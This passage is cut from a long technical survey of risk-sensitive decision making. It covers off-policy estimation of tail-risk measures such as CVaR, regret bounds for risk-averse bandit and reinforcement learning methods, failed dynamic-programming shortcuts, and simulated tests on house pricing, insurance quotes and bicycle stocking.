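where $w_{\max}$ is the largest possible weight. Suppose the logging policy picks the new policy's action one time in five in every context, so that $E[w^2]$ and $w_{\max}$ are both 5. With 10,000 records and 95 percent confidence, ε is at most 0.14. The mean is then off by at most 0.14, but the bound for CVaR at τ = 0.05 is 2.8, which is useless for losses between 0 and 1.

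VaR has no sensitivity constant, so this theorem doesn't cover it. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) builds a confidence band around the distribution function, then finds the highest and lowest values of the user's chosen quantity among the distributions in the band. These two values give an interval that is valid for VaR too, although it may be wide.

A model of the losses can reduce the noise. Let $m_t(x,a)$ be a model's prediction of the probability that action $a$'s loss exceeds $t$, and $m_t(x,\pi)$ its average over the new policy's choices. The doubly robust estimate starts from the model and uses the weighted records to correct it:

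$$\hat G_{\text{DR}}(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[m_t(x_i,\pi)+w_i\big(\mathbf 1\{\ell_i>t\}-m_t(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose the model predicts that the new policy's loss exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.3 in every context. Records 1 and 3 each contribute a correction of 2 × (0 − 0.3), and record 5 contributes 2.5 × (1 − 0.3). The average correction over all five records is 0.11, so the estimate is 0.3 + 0.11 = 0.41, compared with 0.5 from the weights alone. If the logging probabilities are right, the correction removes the model's bias on average, however bad the model is. If the team has to estimate those probabilities, the estimate still converges to the true value as long as either the estimated probabilities or the model's predictions converge to theirs, which is why the method is called doubly robust. The estimate can be negative or can rise as $t$ increases, which a true exceedance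 probability cannot do, so it needs to be adjusted before use.

Huang and colleagues tested the estimators on classification data turned into bandit problems and in a diabetes simulator. On one classification data set, the doubly robust version needed about a tenth as many records as plain weighting to reach the same error. On another, the model was poor at first, and the doubly robust version did worse than plain weighting until there were roughly 1,000 records. In the simulator, the doubly robust version had the lowest error for CVaR at τ = 0.05. Their error bound for it is still at least three times as wide as the comparable one for plain weighting, because the bound doesn't depend on how good the model is.

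### Choosing a policy by its worst plausible risk

Picking the policy with the lowest estimated risk is unreliable, because that policy often has few relevant records, which happen to contain unusually low losses. For example, a log with only twenty plays of B may well contain no disaster. An online learner that wrongly prefers B will see disasters and correct itself, but an offline learner gets no new data before deployment.

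Wan and colleagues therefore reverse the optimism of online bandits. Their method gives each policy the score

$$\hat\rho(\pi)+L\,R(\pi),$$

where $\hat\rho(\pi)$ is the estimated risk and $R(\pi)$ bounds the error in that policy's estimated distribution, and picks the policy with the lowest score. A policy with an estimated risk of 0.30 and a penalty of 0.05 beats one with an estimated risk of 0.20 and a penalty of 0.25.

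The proof is short. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the chosen policy and $\pi^*$ the best in the class, and suppose the error bounds hold for all policies at once. Then

$$\rho(\tilde\pi)\le\hat\rho(\tilde\pi)+LR(\tilde\pi)\le\hat\rho(\pi^*)+LR(\pi^*)\le\rho(\pi^*)+2LR(\pi^*).$$

The first and last steps use the error bounds, and the middle step holds because $\tilde\pi$ has the lowest score. The regret is therefore at most $2LR(\pi^*)$. This bound doesn't depend on how well the log covers the other policies, because their penalties account for poor coverage.

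For the clipped estimate, the penalty uses

$$R(\pi)=(\sigma_\pi+2)\sqrt{\frac8n\Big(\log\frac{20}{\delta}+d\log(nK^2)\Big)}+r_\pi.$$

Here $\sigma_\pi$ is the root-mean-square of $1/\pi_0$ for the policy's chosen actions, over the contexts in the log where $\pi_0$ is above zero for those actions. $r_\pi$ is the share of contexts where it is zero, and the estimate assigns the worst possible outcome to those contexts. The Natarajan dimension $d$ measures how flexible the policy class is. It is the largest number of contexts for which the class can produce every combination of choices between two actions in each context.

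The self-normalised version needs an extra allowance for the average weight differing from 1. If that allowance is too large, the method sets the error bound to 1. The doubly robust version replaces $r_\pi$ with the model's average error in the uncovered contexts, which could be much smaller. But the log has no losses for those actions, so a team can't calculate that error from it and would have to use $r_\pi$ as a safe substitute, losing the advantage.

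Suppose the logging policy picks the best policy's action with probability at least $p_{\min}$ in every context, a condition called overlap. The regret is then of order

$$L\sqrt{\frac{d}{n\,p_{\min}}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. For the mean, *Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022) had already proved a bound of this order and a matching lower bound.

### Does controlling the tail cost nothing extra?

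Wan and colleagues' claim that general risk measures add no difficulty holds for the rate but not for the constant $L$, which can greatly change the amount of data required. For example, with a million records, three actions, $d$ = 5, an overlap of 0.2 in every context and 95 percent confidence, the penalty formula guarantees a regret of at most 0.37 for the mean. The same guarantee for CVaR at τ = 0.05 would take about 550 million records.

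Their lower bound doesn't settle the question for CVaR. It limits how close the chosen policy's loss distribution can get to the best one, measured by the area between the two distribution functions, and it requires the risk measure to be monotone, which excludes mean-variance. It becomes a bound on risk only if the risk also rises by at least a fixed multiple of that area. The paper says CVaR satisfies this under "mild regularity conditions". But in the hard problem used in the proof, every action has a loss of 1 at least a quarter of the time. The worst 5 percent of outcomes are then all losses of 1 under any policy, so every policy has the same CVaR and the regret is zero.

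A small change to the problem gives a real lower bound, although the calculation is not in the paper. If the two competing actions in each context have losses of 1 with probability near τ/2, the log must distinguish rare events, and the same argument gives a CVaR regret of at least order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{\tau\,n\,p_{\min}}}$$

once $n$ is large enough. At τ = 0.05, CVaR therefore needs about twenty times as many records as the mean for the same regret. The guarantee of Wan and colleagues, with its factor of 1/τ, needs about 400 times as many.

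Much of that gap probably comes from the analysis. The small variance of the tail, which reduced the online bounds, also reduces the standard error of the CVaR estimated from weighted records to about $\sqrt{w_{\max}/(\tau n)}$. In the earlier example with 10,000 records and a largest weight of 5, this is 0.1, while the general bound was 2.8.

This calculation relies on estimating the probability of large losses directly, using a weighted count of the few records that have them. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* that a weighted distribution function tends to be noisiest near its upper end, because nearly every record contributes there, and that is the end that matters for losses.

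In *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, Bourigault and Bourigault (2026) compare two kinds of method for a related task, certifying from a log that at most a share $u$ of losses will exceed a budget. They prove that on one family of problems, when the safe policy's margin is a fixed fraction of $u$, a method with access to the full log needs a number of records proportional to $1/u$, while a method that keeps only the weighted indicators of losses within the budget needs a number proportional to $1/u^2$. Those indicators are zero for every record over the budget, so they don't show which action caused the failure.

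Another test used RouterBench, a data set for deciding which of five language models should answer each prompt. The operator wanted at least 95 percent of requests to stay within a cost budget. Counting the requests that exceeded the budget required about 1,900 records for a 90 percent chance of certifying a policy, while the corresponding method based on the ordinary distribution function required 26,700. A team that has discarded its raw logs can still recover the better certificate if it stored, for each candidate policy, the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares. Like VaR, the certificate limits how often losses exceed the budget, but not how large they are.

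### What the log has to contain

All these weighted estimates need the logging probabilities, and the logging policy must have randomised. If it always chose the same action in some contexts, the log contains no losses for other actions there. Wan and colleagues present their treatment of such contexts as an advantage over earlier pessimistic methods for the mean, which rule out any policy without full overlap. The advantage seems to come from knowing the worst possible loss, which would help just as much with the mean. Their treatment also adds a large penalty when the tail is narrow. If 2 percent of contexts have no overlap, they add 0.02 to the error bound and 0.4 to the CVaR penalty at τ = 0.05.

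The theory also assumes that the records are independent and come from a fixed logging policy. Logs from a single epoch of FALCON satisfy this because its probabilities stay fixed within the epoch, but logs from a bandit that updates after every round do not. Even within an epoch, the overlap may be small. With three actions and a gap weight of 100, inverse gap weighting may play an action with probability as low as 1/103. Learning a policy that relies on such actions takes about twenty times as many records as learning one with an overlap of 0.2.

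Losses must also have a known upper limit, which is awkward for running times. Wan and colleagues leave unbounded losses to later work, and they report no experiments, so it is unknown how well the penalty works on real logs. Their appendix defines CVaR as the average of the highest rewards, so a learner that maximised it would seek risk. A team that wants to avoid risk needs the average of the lowest rewards instead, which has the same sensitivity constant.

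Their method controls population risk, so it can accept a high risk in one context to lower the pooled tail. Fang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Distribution-First Framework for Learning Risk-Sensitive Individualized Treatment Rules*, use per-context risk instead. For each of two treatments, they model the whole outcome distribution given a patient's characteristics and compute a chosen risk measure from it as the treatment's score. They then recommend the treatment with the better score. The regret is at most twice the largest error in the estimated scores across all patients and both treatments.

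This approach doesn't need the exact logging probabilities, but every patient must have had a reasonable chance of getting either treatment, and the recorded characteristics must include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Fang and colleagues also warn that a model with a good overall fit may still fit the lower tail poorly. Their rule has no penalty for uncertainty, so it could recommend a rarely used treatment because a handful of similar patients happened to do well on it.

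## What changes when losses add up over many steps?

In a contextual bandit, an action affects only a single loss, not later contexts. But when a patient is treated in stages, the first drug changes the patient's condition, and the doctor chooses the second drug for that new condition. The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process. An episode has $H$ steps, and at each step the learner sees a state, picks an action and observes a loss. The state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state. Reinforcement learning is the study of how to find a good policy when those probabilities are unknown.

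Someone who knows the probabilities and wants a low mean loss can plan backwards from the last step, where the best action in each state is the one with the lowest mean loss. At each earlier step, the planner adds each action's own mean loss to the mean loss that will follow it, and picks the action with the lowest total. The equation that links the value of one step to the value of the next is called a Bellman equation. The method works because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so past losses don't affect the best next action.

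With a risk measure ρ, the objective can take two forms. Static risk applies ρ once, to the total loss of the episode. Iterated risk applies ρ to the last loss, adds the result to the loss before it, applies ρ again, and continues back to the start. For three steps, the two are

$$\rho(\ell_1+\ell_2+\ell_3)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho\big(\ell_1+\rho(\ell_2+\rho(\ell_3))\big).$$

A limit on how long the slowest 5 percent of multi-stage jobs take is a static target, and most CVaR theory concerns static risk. Below, total losses lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise.

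### Why the best plan needs a memory

Suppose the first loss is 0 or 0.5 with equal chance, and the learner can't influence it. The learner then reaches the same state in both cases and has two actions. "Safe" adds a loss of 0.2. "Risky" adds 0.5 with probability 0.2 and otherwise adds nothing. There are four possible plans, which have these CVaRs at τ = 0.6:

| After a first loss of 0 | After a first loss of 0.5 | Possible totals | CVaR |
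|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0.2 (50%), 0.7 (50%) | 0.617 |
| Risky | Risky | 0 (40%), 0.5 (50%), 1.0 (10%) | 0.583 |
| Safe | Risky | 0.2 (50%), 0.5 (40%), 1.0 (10%) | 0.533 |
| Risky | Safe | 0 (40%), 0.5 (10%), 0.7 (50%) | 0.667 |

The best plan is to act safely after a low first loss and take a risk after a high one. A policy that depends only on the current state can't do this, because the state doesn't include the first loss.

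Under the best plan, the tail begins at a total of 0.2. After a good start, the safe action keeps the total at that level, while the risky action pushes it 0.3 higher one time in five. After a bad start, the total is above 0.2 whatever the learner does, so only the mean of the second loss matters, and the risky action has the lower mean. Static CVaR can therefore make a learner take more risk after large losses. A clinic or a trading desk might not want that behaviour, and should know about it before choosing this objective.

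The plan is also hard to stick to. After a good start, someone who applies CVaR at τ = 0.6 to the remaining loss alone gets 0.2 for the safe action and 0.1/0.6 = 0.167 for the risky one, and so abandons the plan. This conflict is called time inconsistency. Wang, Liang and colleagues point out that many popular algorithms make the same mistake, because they predict the distribution of the remaining loss at each step and pick the action with the lowest predicted risk. In the example, they would choose the risky action every time and get a CVaR of 0.583.

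### Adding a budget to the state

A policy that used the full history of states, actions and losses could follow the best plan, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that the current state and one extra number are enough.

By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, the CVaR of the total loss $L$ is the minimum over $c$ of $c+E[(L-c)_+]/\tau$. Minimising over policies and over $c$ can happen in either order, so the planner can fix $c$ first and look for the policy with the lowest mean excess over it. That is an ordinary problem about a mean, provided the learner knows how much of $c$ is left. The planner therefore adds a budget $b$ to the state. It starts at $c$ and falls by each loss, and it can become negative. If $V_h(s,b)$ is the lowest mean excess from step $h$ onwards, then

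$$V_h(s,b)=\min_a E\big[V_{h+1}(s',\,b-\ell)\big],\qquad V_{H+1}(s,b)=(-b)_+,$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The lowest CVaR is the minimum over $c$ of $c+V_1(s_1,c)/\tau$.

In the example with $c$ = 0.2, a good start leaves a budget of 0.2, and the safe action uses all of it, so the excess is 0. A bad start leaves a budget of −0.3, and the risky action gives a mean excess of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The average excess is 0.2, so the score is 0.2 + 0.2/0.6 = 0.533.

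A search that changes $c$ in small steps can miss the best value. In the example, the score stays at 0.583 as $c$ goes from 0 to 0.125, drops to 0.533 at 0.2, and then rises again, so small steps from a starting point below 0.125 bring no improvement. Wang, Kallus and Sun instead round all losses to multiples of a small η and try every budget on that grid. The rounding adds at most $H\eta/\tau$ to the regret of each episode. With ten steps and τ = 0.05, keeping this bound to 0.02 requires η = 0.0001, or about 10,000 budget levels, and computing time grows with the square of the number of levels.

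The extra number adds much less to the amount of data needed. The learner already knows how the budget changes, because it just subtracts each observed loss. It still has to learn the transitions between the original states, but data collected at one budget is equally informative about those transitions at every other budget.

### A reduction to ordinary reinforcement learning

The same device works for a whole family of risk measures, which Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle named optimized certainty equivalents. For losses, they have the form

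$$\min_c\big\{c+E[\varphi(L-c)]\big\},$$

where φ is a penalty function. With $\varphi(x)=\max(x,0)/\tau$, this is CVaR. With $\varphi(x)=x+\lambda x^2$, the best $c$ is the mean and the result is the mean-variance criterion. With $\varphi(x)=(e^{\beta x}-1)/\beta$, it is entropic risk, and the expression inside the expectation, with $c$ added, is the error function that elicits entropic risk.

Wang, Liang and colleagues use this form to turn existing reinforcement learning algorithms into risk-sensitive ones. They keep the budget in the state, charge nothing until the end of the episode, and then charge φ of the amount by which the total exceeds $c$. Any algorithm that explores by optimism can then serve as a subroutine. Before each episode:

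1. The subroutine supplies an optimistic estimate $\hat V(c)$ of the lowest achievable mean penalty for each starting budget $c$.
2. The learner picks the $\hat c$ with the lowest $\hat c+\hat V(\hat c)$.
3. The subroutine supplies a policy for that budget, and the learner follows it for one episode.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let $c^*$ be the best starting budget and $V^*(c^*)$ its true mean penalty. Since the estimates are optimistic, the lowest achievable risk is

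$$c^*+V^*(c^*)\ge c^*+\hat V(c^*)\ge\hat c+\hat V(\hat c).$$

The risk is defined as a minimum over all $c$, so the risk of the learner's policy is at most $\hat c+V^\pi(\hat c)$, where $V^\pi(\hat c)$ is the policy's true mean penalty. The regret in the episode is therefore at most $V^\pi(\hat c)-\hat V(\hat c)$, the gap between the true mean penalty and the subroutine's estimate. An ordinary regret analysis already bounds the sum of these gaps.

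The resulting regret over $T$ episodes is at most $M\cdot\text{Reg}(T)$, where $\text{Reg}(T)$ is the subroutine's regret bound for losses between 0 and 1 and $M$ is the largest size of the penalty. For CVaR and entropic risk, $M$ equals the earlier sensitivity constants, $1/\tau$ and $(e^\beta-1)/\beta$. For mean-variance, it is $1+\lambda$. With $S$ states and $K$ actions, a standard subroutine gives regret of order $M\sqrt{SKHT}$, up to logarithmic factors.

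The expectile isn't in this family, but the budget works for it too, by a short calculation that is not in the paper. By the earlier balance condition, the expectile of the total is at most $b$ exactly when $(1-q)E[(L-b)_+]-qE[(b-L)_+]$ is at most zero. For a fixed $b$, minimising that expression is an ordinary problem with a penalty at the end of the episode. The minimum falls as $b$ rises, so repeatedly halving the range of $b$ finds the lowest achievable expectile. In the example at q = 0.08, the best plan is risky after a good start and safe after a bad one, which is the plan that CVaR at τ = 0.6 ranks last. Its expectile is 0.652, compared with 0.66 for always choosing safe.

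### The policy-gradient version

Many practitioners train neural networks with policy gradients, which adjust a policy's parameters in small steps to reduce its expected loss. These methods don't explore strategically, so Wang, Liang and colleagues train the policy on starting budgets drawn evenly from a finite set, which they assume contains every possible total loss. After each update, the algorithm estimates the mean penalty for each starting budget and deploys the policy with the lowest-scoring budget.

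They prove that the method converges to the best policy if the underlying gradient method does, and that an upper bound on the risk never rises between updates, except through errors in estimating the policy's value. Earlier guarantees for risk-sensitive policy gradients covered only convergence to a local optimum as training continues indefinitely. The drawback is a factor equal to the number of budgets, which is large if totals are measured in fine increments.

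Their test problem has the same structure as the example but uses rewards. The first reward is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the second is either a certain 0.5 or a gamble that pays 1.5 with probability 0.75. The worst quarter of outcomes averages 0.75 under the best plan and 0.5 under the best plan without memory. The optimistic algorithm averaged 0.75 over ten runs and the gradient algorithm 0.71. With neural networks, training stalled at the level of a memoryless policy after about 2,000 steps and reached the optimum after about 8,000, so stopping at the first plateau would have hidden the benefit of memory.

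### How much regret does CVaR add?

Wang, Kallus and Sun extend their lower bound for bandits to problems with many steps. They build a tree in which each sequence of actions leads to its own final state, and losses occur only at the end. The learner then faces a bandit with one arm for each final state and action, so the unavoidable regret is of order $\sqrt{SKT/\tau}$. The number of steps doesn't appear separately because the total loss is at most 1.

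Their algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, assumes that the learner knows the loss distribution for each state and action and must learn only the transitions. It estimates the transition probabilities from counts, then works backwards over all states and budgets. It subtracts a bonus from each estimated excess, and this bonus shrinks as the learner visits that state and action more often. With a simple bonus, the regret is of order $\sqrt{SKHT}/\tau$. A bonus based on the variance removes the factor of $\sqrt{H}$, because the variances of the separate steps add up to the variance of the final excess over $c$.

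That variance also determines how the regret depends on τ. The variance is always at most 1, which gives regret of order $\sqrt{SKT}/\tau$. If it is about τ, the regret falls to $\sqrt{SKT/\tau}$ and matches the lower bound. The variance is at most τ in the earlier bandit analysis, where $c$ is the VaR, but in the multi-step problem the learner's chosen $c$ might be far from the VaR. Wang, Kallus and Sun ruled this out by assuming that the total loss under every policy has a density above some minimum. Totals with only a few possible values, like those in the example, violate this assumption.

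Chen found in August 2026 that the same algorithm doesn't need it. A threshold of $c$ = 1 leaves no excess, so its score is 1. The learner picks a threshold whose estimated score is no higher, so $\hat c+\hat V(\hat c)/\tau\le 1$, where $\hat V$ is now the estimated mean excess. Hence $\hat V(\hat c)$ is at most τ, and the true mean excess is at most τ plus the estimation error. Since the excess lies between 0 and 1, its variance is no larger than its mean. The argument doesn't depend on where the VaR is. It also applies to the reduction of Wang, Liang and colleagues when the target is CVaR and the subroutine's regret shrinks with the variance.

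The other terms in Chen's bound, which still grow with 1/τ, become negligible once $T$ is well above both $S^2K^2H^4/\tau^2$ and $S^3KH^2/\tau$. With 10 states, 3 actions, 5 steps and τ = 0.05, the first threshold is 225 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Even for a problem this small, the theorem shows how regret grows in the long run but gives little information about regret in the first million episodes.

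### Entropic risk without a budget

Entropic risk avoids the extra state. Since $e^{\beta(\ell_1+\ell_2)}=e^{\beta\ell_1}e^{\beta\ell_2}$, past losses multiply the score of every remaining action by the same factor and can't change which is best. The planner can work backwards with

$$W_h(s)=\min_a E\big[e^{\beta\ell}\,W_{h+1}(s')\big],\qquad W_{H+1}(s)=1,$$

and the lowest entropic risk is $\frac1\beta\log W_1(s_1)$. This is the exponential Bellman equation. In the example, the planner prefers the risky action when β is below about 3.8 and the safe one when it is above, whatever the first loss was. The static and iterated versions of entropic risk are also equal, so there is no time inconsistency. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, cite a proof that entropic risk is the only utility-based measure with this consistency.

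The learner can need much more data as the number of steps grows. Suppose each of $H$ steps can have a loss of up to 1, and a policy has a total loss of $H$ with probability $e^{-\beta H}$ and 0 otherwise. That failure contributes $e^{\beta H}\times e^{-\beta H}=1$ to the expected exponential, which roughly doubles it and raises the entropic risk from 0 to about $0.69/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ and ten steps, the learner has to detect an event that happens about once in 22,000 episodes.

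Fei and colleagues published the first regret bounds in 2020, with an exponent proportional to $\beta H^2$. In 2021 they used the exponential Bellman equation to reduce it to βH. Essakine and Vernade study how many episodes it takes to find a policy within ε of the best. For small ε, they prove that the number is of order

$$\frac{SKH}{\beta^2\varepsilon^2}\,e^{|\beta|G},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $G$ is the largest total reward any episode can yield. Their lower and upper bounds agree on this. The best earlier guarantees had $2|\beta|H$ in the exponent. When $G=H=10$ and β = 1, the exponential factor falls from 485 million to 22,000.

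The saving comes from the logarithm in the definition of entropic risk, because of which only the relative error in the expected exponential matters. When the exponential ranges between 1 and $e^{\beta G}$, its variance can be of order $e^{2\beta G}$, but that variance divided by the square of the mean is at most of order $e^{\beta G}$. The same reasoning gives a regret bound whose leading term grows with $e^{|\beta|G/2}$, although another term still grows with $e^{|\beta|H}$ and can dominate in short runs.

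Using $G$ instead of $H$ matters when losses are sparse. A process with a hundred steps but a total loss of at most 1 has a factor of about $e^\beta$, which is 148 at β = 5. The leading term of the regret then grows like $e^{\beta/2}$, as in the earlier bound for contextual bandits. If the total loss can reach 100, no realistic amount of data is enough at β = 5.

### Measuring risk again at every step

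Iterated risk has a Bellman equation for any of the usual measures. The planner replaces the expected value of what follows with its risk, and the best policy needs no memory beyond the current state. Iterated risk is also time-consistent, and according to *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020), earlier work had shown that only measures built by iterating static ones are. In the example at τ = 0.6, the risky action is best under iterated CVaR after either start, and someone who replanned at the second step would also choose it.

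The resulting score can be hard to interpret. Suppose each of ten independent steps has a loss of 0.1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. At τ = 0.05, the CVaR of each step is 0.1, so the iterated CVaR is 1.0. The total loss is that high only if all ten steps have a loss, which has a probability of about one in ten trillion. The static CVaR of the total loss is 0.225. A policy that avoids steps with a small chance of loss may therefore give up a lot to prevent an outcome that almost never happens.

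Iterated CVaR can also understate the tail risk of the total loss. In an earlier example, two equally likely contexts each had a CVaR of 0.5, but the pooled losses had a CVaR of 0.625. If the context is drawn at the first step and the loss at the second, the iterated CVaR is 0.5 and the static CVaR is 0.625. A team that has promised something about the total loss should therefore measure the total directly.

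Iterated risk fits better when each step needs its own protection, or when the decision maker will reconsider at every step. It also suits planning by simulation. In *Beyond Expected Values*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) adapt Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, to iterated CVaR. Their version stores a distribution of results for each action it tries, where ordinary tree search stores only an average. It draws a randomly reweighted version of that distribution, as in the CVaR bandit algorithm of Baudry and colleagues, and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The error in the estimated value of the starting state falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of simulated runs. Storing distributions on a fixed grid adds a further error that more runs don't remove.

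Entropic risk has two versions when later losses are discounted, so that a loss $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ with $\gamma < 1$. In the static version, the effective risk parameter for that loss is $\beta\gamma^t$, which makes the objective almost risk-neutral about the distant future. The iterated version uses the same $\beta$ at every step, and one fixed decision rule is optimal throughout.

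*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, October 2026) studies the iterated version with a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action. The effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $H$. The paper analyzes a simple method that estimates the transitions from an equal number of samples for each state and action, then plans as if the estimates were exact. It shows that this method needs a number of samples proportional to $e^{|\beta|/(1-\gamma)}$, which matches the exponential factor in the known lower bound. The previous analysis of the same method had twice that exponent. The upper and lower bounds still differ in other factors. At γ = 0.9, the upper bound is about 100 times the lower bound for estimating the value of each action, and can be up to 10,000 times the lower bound for finding a good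 policy.

### When there are too many states to count

The bounds so far grow with the number of states, so they are useless when the state is a patient record or a camera image. Chen, Zhang and colleagues use a class of models instead of counting states, as regression does for contextual bandits. In one version, the learner keeps every transition model consistent with the data, picks the model and policy with the lowest predicted risk, runs the policy for one episode, and removes the models that don't fit the new data. The regret is at most the risk measure's sensitivity constant times the accumulated error in the predicted distribution of the total loss. When each step's loss can reach 1, that constant is $H/\tau$ for CVaR and $(e^{\beta H}-1)/\beta$ for entropic risk.

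Another version models the distribution of the remaining loss directly and needs a stronger assumption than realizability, called completeness. If the learner takes any distribution in the class for the next step and works back one step, the result must also be in the class. Adding candidates to the class preserves realizability but can break completeness, because the class must also contain each new candidate's one-step result. A larger model, the usual remedy for a class that is too small, may therefore fail here.

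Wang, Liang and colleagues need the same assumption when they apply their reduction to observations with a lot of irrelevant, uncontrollable detail. They note that the assumption is necessary even for the mean, unless the learner can reset a simulator to any earlier state. For problems whose transitions depend on a small number $d$ of hidden features, a different subroutine estimates the transition model directly. The regret is then of order $MH^3Kd^2\sqrt T$, and the budget does not make the model harder to learn.

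### Two shortcuts that fail

Tracking the budget looked impractical because it can take any value in a range, so in 2015 Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed tracking a tail fraction instead. The idea is sound for a fixed policy. The CVaR of the total is the result of an opponent dividing the worst share τ among the possible next states, each of which then has its own CVaR at its own tail fraction. Chow and colleagues turned this into a planning method by choosing the best action for every state and every tail fraction.

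Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the planning method can give the wrong answer however finely it divides the tail fractions. In their counterexample, two states are equally likely and τ = 0.5. In the first state, the learner can accept a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and gains 100 otherwise, or decline it and get nothing. In the second, it always gains 10. The worst half of the outcomes averages 0 if the learner declines and −14 if it accepts, so the best possible result is 0. The planning method instead computes a gain of 4.

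The method goes wrong because it lets the learner respond to the opponent's division of the tail, while a real learner has to settle on a policy before anyone knows which outcomes will form the tail. If the opponent puts the whole tail in the first state, the learner accepts the gamble, whose mean there is a gain of 40. If the opponent puts 40 percent of the tail there, the learner declines. The opponent does best with 60 percent, where accepting and declining both give 4. Responding afterwards can only help the learner, so the method never overstates the risk but sometimes understates it, which is the more dangerous error. The method gives the correct 0.533 for the safe and risky actions in the earlier example, so a few successful tests on small problems would not reveal the fault.

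At least five later papers had built on or extended the method, and one had applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles. Hau and colleagues show that a similar approach does work for VaR, because it involves two maximisations, whose order doesn't matter, and no opponent. For Ahmadi-Javid's EVaR, a published version failed even at evaluating a fixed policy. Methods that keep a budget are unaffected.

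The other shortcut applies policy gradients directly to CVaR, training only on the worst fraction τ of episodes. At τ = 0.05, this discards 95 percent of the data, including every success. Suppose an established strategy always has a total loss of 0.6 and a new one always has 0.2. At τ = 0.1, CVaR stays at 0.6 until the learner uses the new strategy in more than 90 percent of episodes, because until then the worst tenth all come from the old one. During that time the gradient is zero, so training doesn't shift the learner toward the better strategy. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) called this "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. They start training with τ at 1, where every episode counts, and lower it gradually. They also sample difficult conditions more often so that the learner still gets enough bad outcomes to train on.

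Training on many budgets avoids the same barrier. With a starting budget of 0.2, the old strategy exceeds the budget by 0.4 and the new one doesn't exceed it, so every successful episode moves the policy toward the new strategy. With a budget of 0.6, neither strategy exceeds it and the gradient is zero again. An algorithm that fixed its budget at the current VaR, 0.6 here, would not learn the new strategy.

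## What happened when these methods were tried on practical tasks?

Farsang and colleagues tested their expectile algorithms on seven data sets about house prices, life insurance, bicycle rental and database queries. The insurance and database tests have a short list of actions and use the version based on SquareCB. In the house-price and bicycle tests, the action can take any value in a range, so they use the version for smoothed regret. All seven tests are simulations on recorded data, not live trials. Each data set has enough information to calculate what any action would have earned, under an assumed rule for how customers respond. The simulation gives the learner a context, lets it choose an action, and reveals the result of only that action.

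Most comparisons are between a risk-averse learner with q = 0.2 and a risk-neutral one with q = 0.5, which corresponds to ordinary squared error. The team tuned each learner by trying 59 random combinations of settings and keeping the best. That is easy in a simulation, but a live system can't rerun the same customer interactions with different settings. The pricing and bicycle figures below are midpoints of 95 percent intervals, and higher scores are better throughout.

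### Lower prices and fewer failed sales

In the house-pricing tests, a house sells at the learner's price if that price is no higher than the actual listing price, and otherwise the learner earns nothing. On data from 33,656 homes in Perth, risk aversion cut failed sales from 23.6 to 9.7 percent but also lowered average revenue from 31.2 to 29.8, in the paper's scaled units. On data from 21,613 homes in King County, failed sales fell from 17.8 to 9.0 percent and revenue fell from 28.2 to 26.5.

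The population expectile of revenue in Perth also rose, from about 18 to 22, although the algorithm targets risk within each context and its guarantee doesn't cover this measure. But caution is probably less valuable in practice than in the simulation, because a real seller whose house doesn't sell still owns it and can lower the price.

The insurance test has 59,381 applicants, each with a risk level from 1 to 8. The learner quotes a level for each applicant. If the quote is too high, the customer goes elsewhere and the profit is zero. Otherwise, the profit is 100, minus 10 for each level the quote is too low. Risk aversion cut failed sales from 16.7 percent to 0.07 percent, but average profit fell from 60.9 to 53.6.

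The risk-averse learner seems to have avoided failed sales by quoting nearly everyone the lowest level, making almost no use of the context. Because almost no sales failed, its profit of 53.6 means that its quotes were on average 4.64 levels too low. The average applicant in the data set is at level 5.64, so a seller who quoted level 1 to everyone would also earn 53.6 and would never lose a sale.

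The learner wasn't malfunctioning, because level 1 gives the highest expectile of profit at q = 0.2 of the eight possible fixed quotes. That expectile is about 41.6, and the learner's was between 41.4 and 41.7, so it gained little from the context. The risk-neutral learner didn't gain much from the context either, since quoting level 5 to everyone would earn 60.0, although it would lose more sales. A team that sees a large fall in bad outcomes should check whether a fixed rule would do as well.

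### Is tail control cheap?

Farsang and colleagues conclude that controlling the tail reduces average performance by a smaller percentage than it reduces bad outcomes. The bicycle tests are a harder check of this claim. The learner sees the date and the weather and decides how many bicycles to stock. Each bicycle costs a third of what it earns if a customer rents it. The manager wants to avoid paying for bicycles that nobody rents, so selling out is the good outcome and unsold stock is the bad one.

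In Chicago, risk aversion raised the share of periods in which stock sold out from 20 to 50 percent, and average profit fell from 3.8 to 2.2. The table shows the changes in all six pricing and stocking tests. The bad outcome was a failed sale in the pricing tests and unsold stock in the bicycle tests.

| Test | Bad outcomes, q = 0.5 | Bad outcomes, q = 0.2 | Change in bad outcomes | Change in average profit |
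|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses, Perth | 23.6% | 9.7% | −59% | −5% |
| Houses, King County | 17.8% | 9.0% | −50% | −6% |
| Insurance | 16.7% | 0.07% | −99.6% | −12% |
| Bicycles, Chicago | 80% | 50% | −38% | −42% |
| Bicycles, Washington DC | 81% | 69% | −15% | −21% |
| Bicycles, London | 71% | 43% | −40% | −26% |

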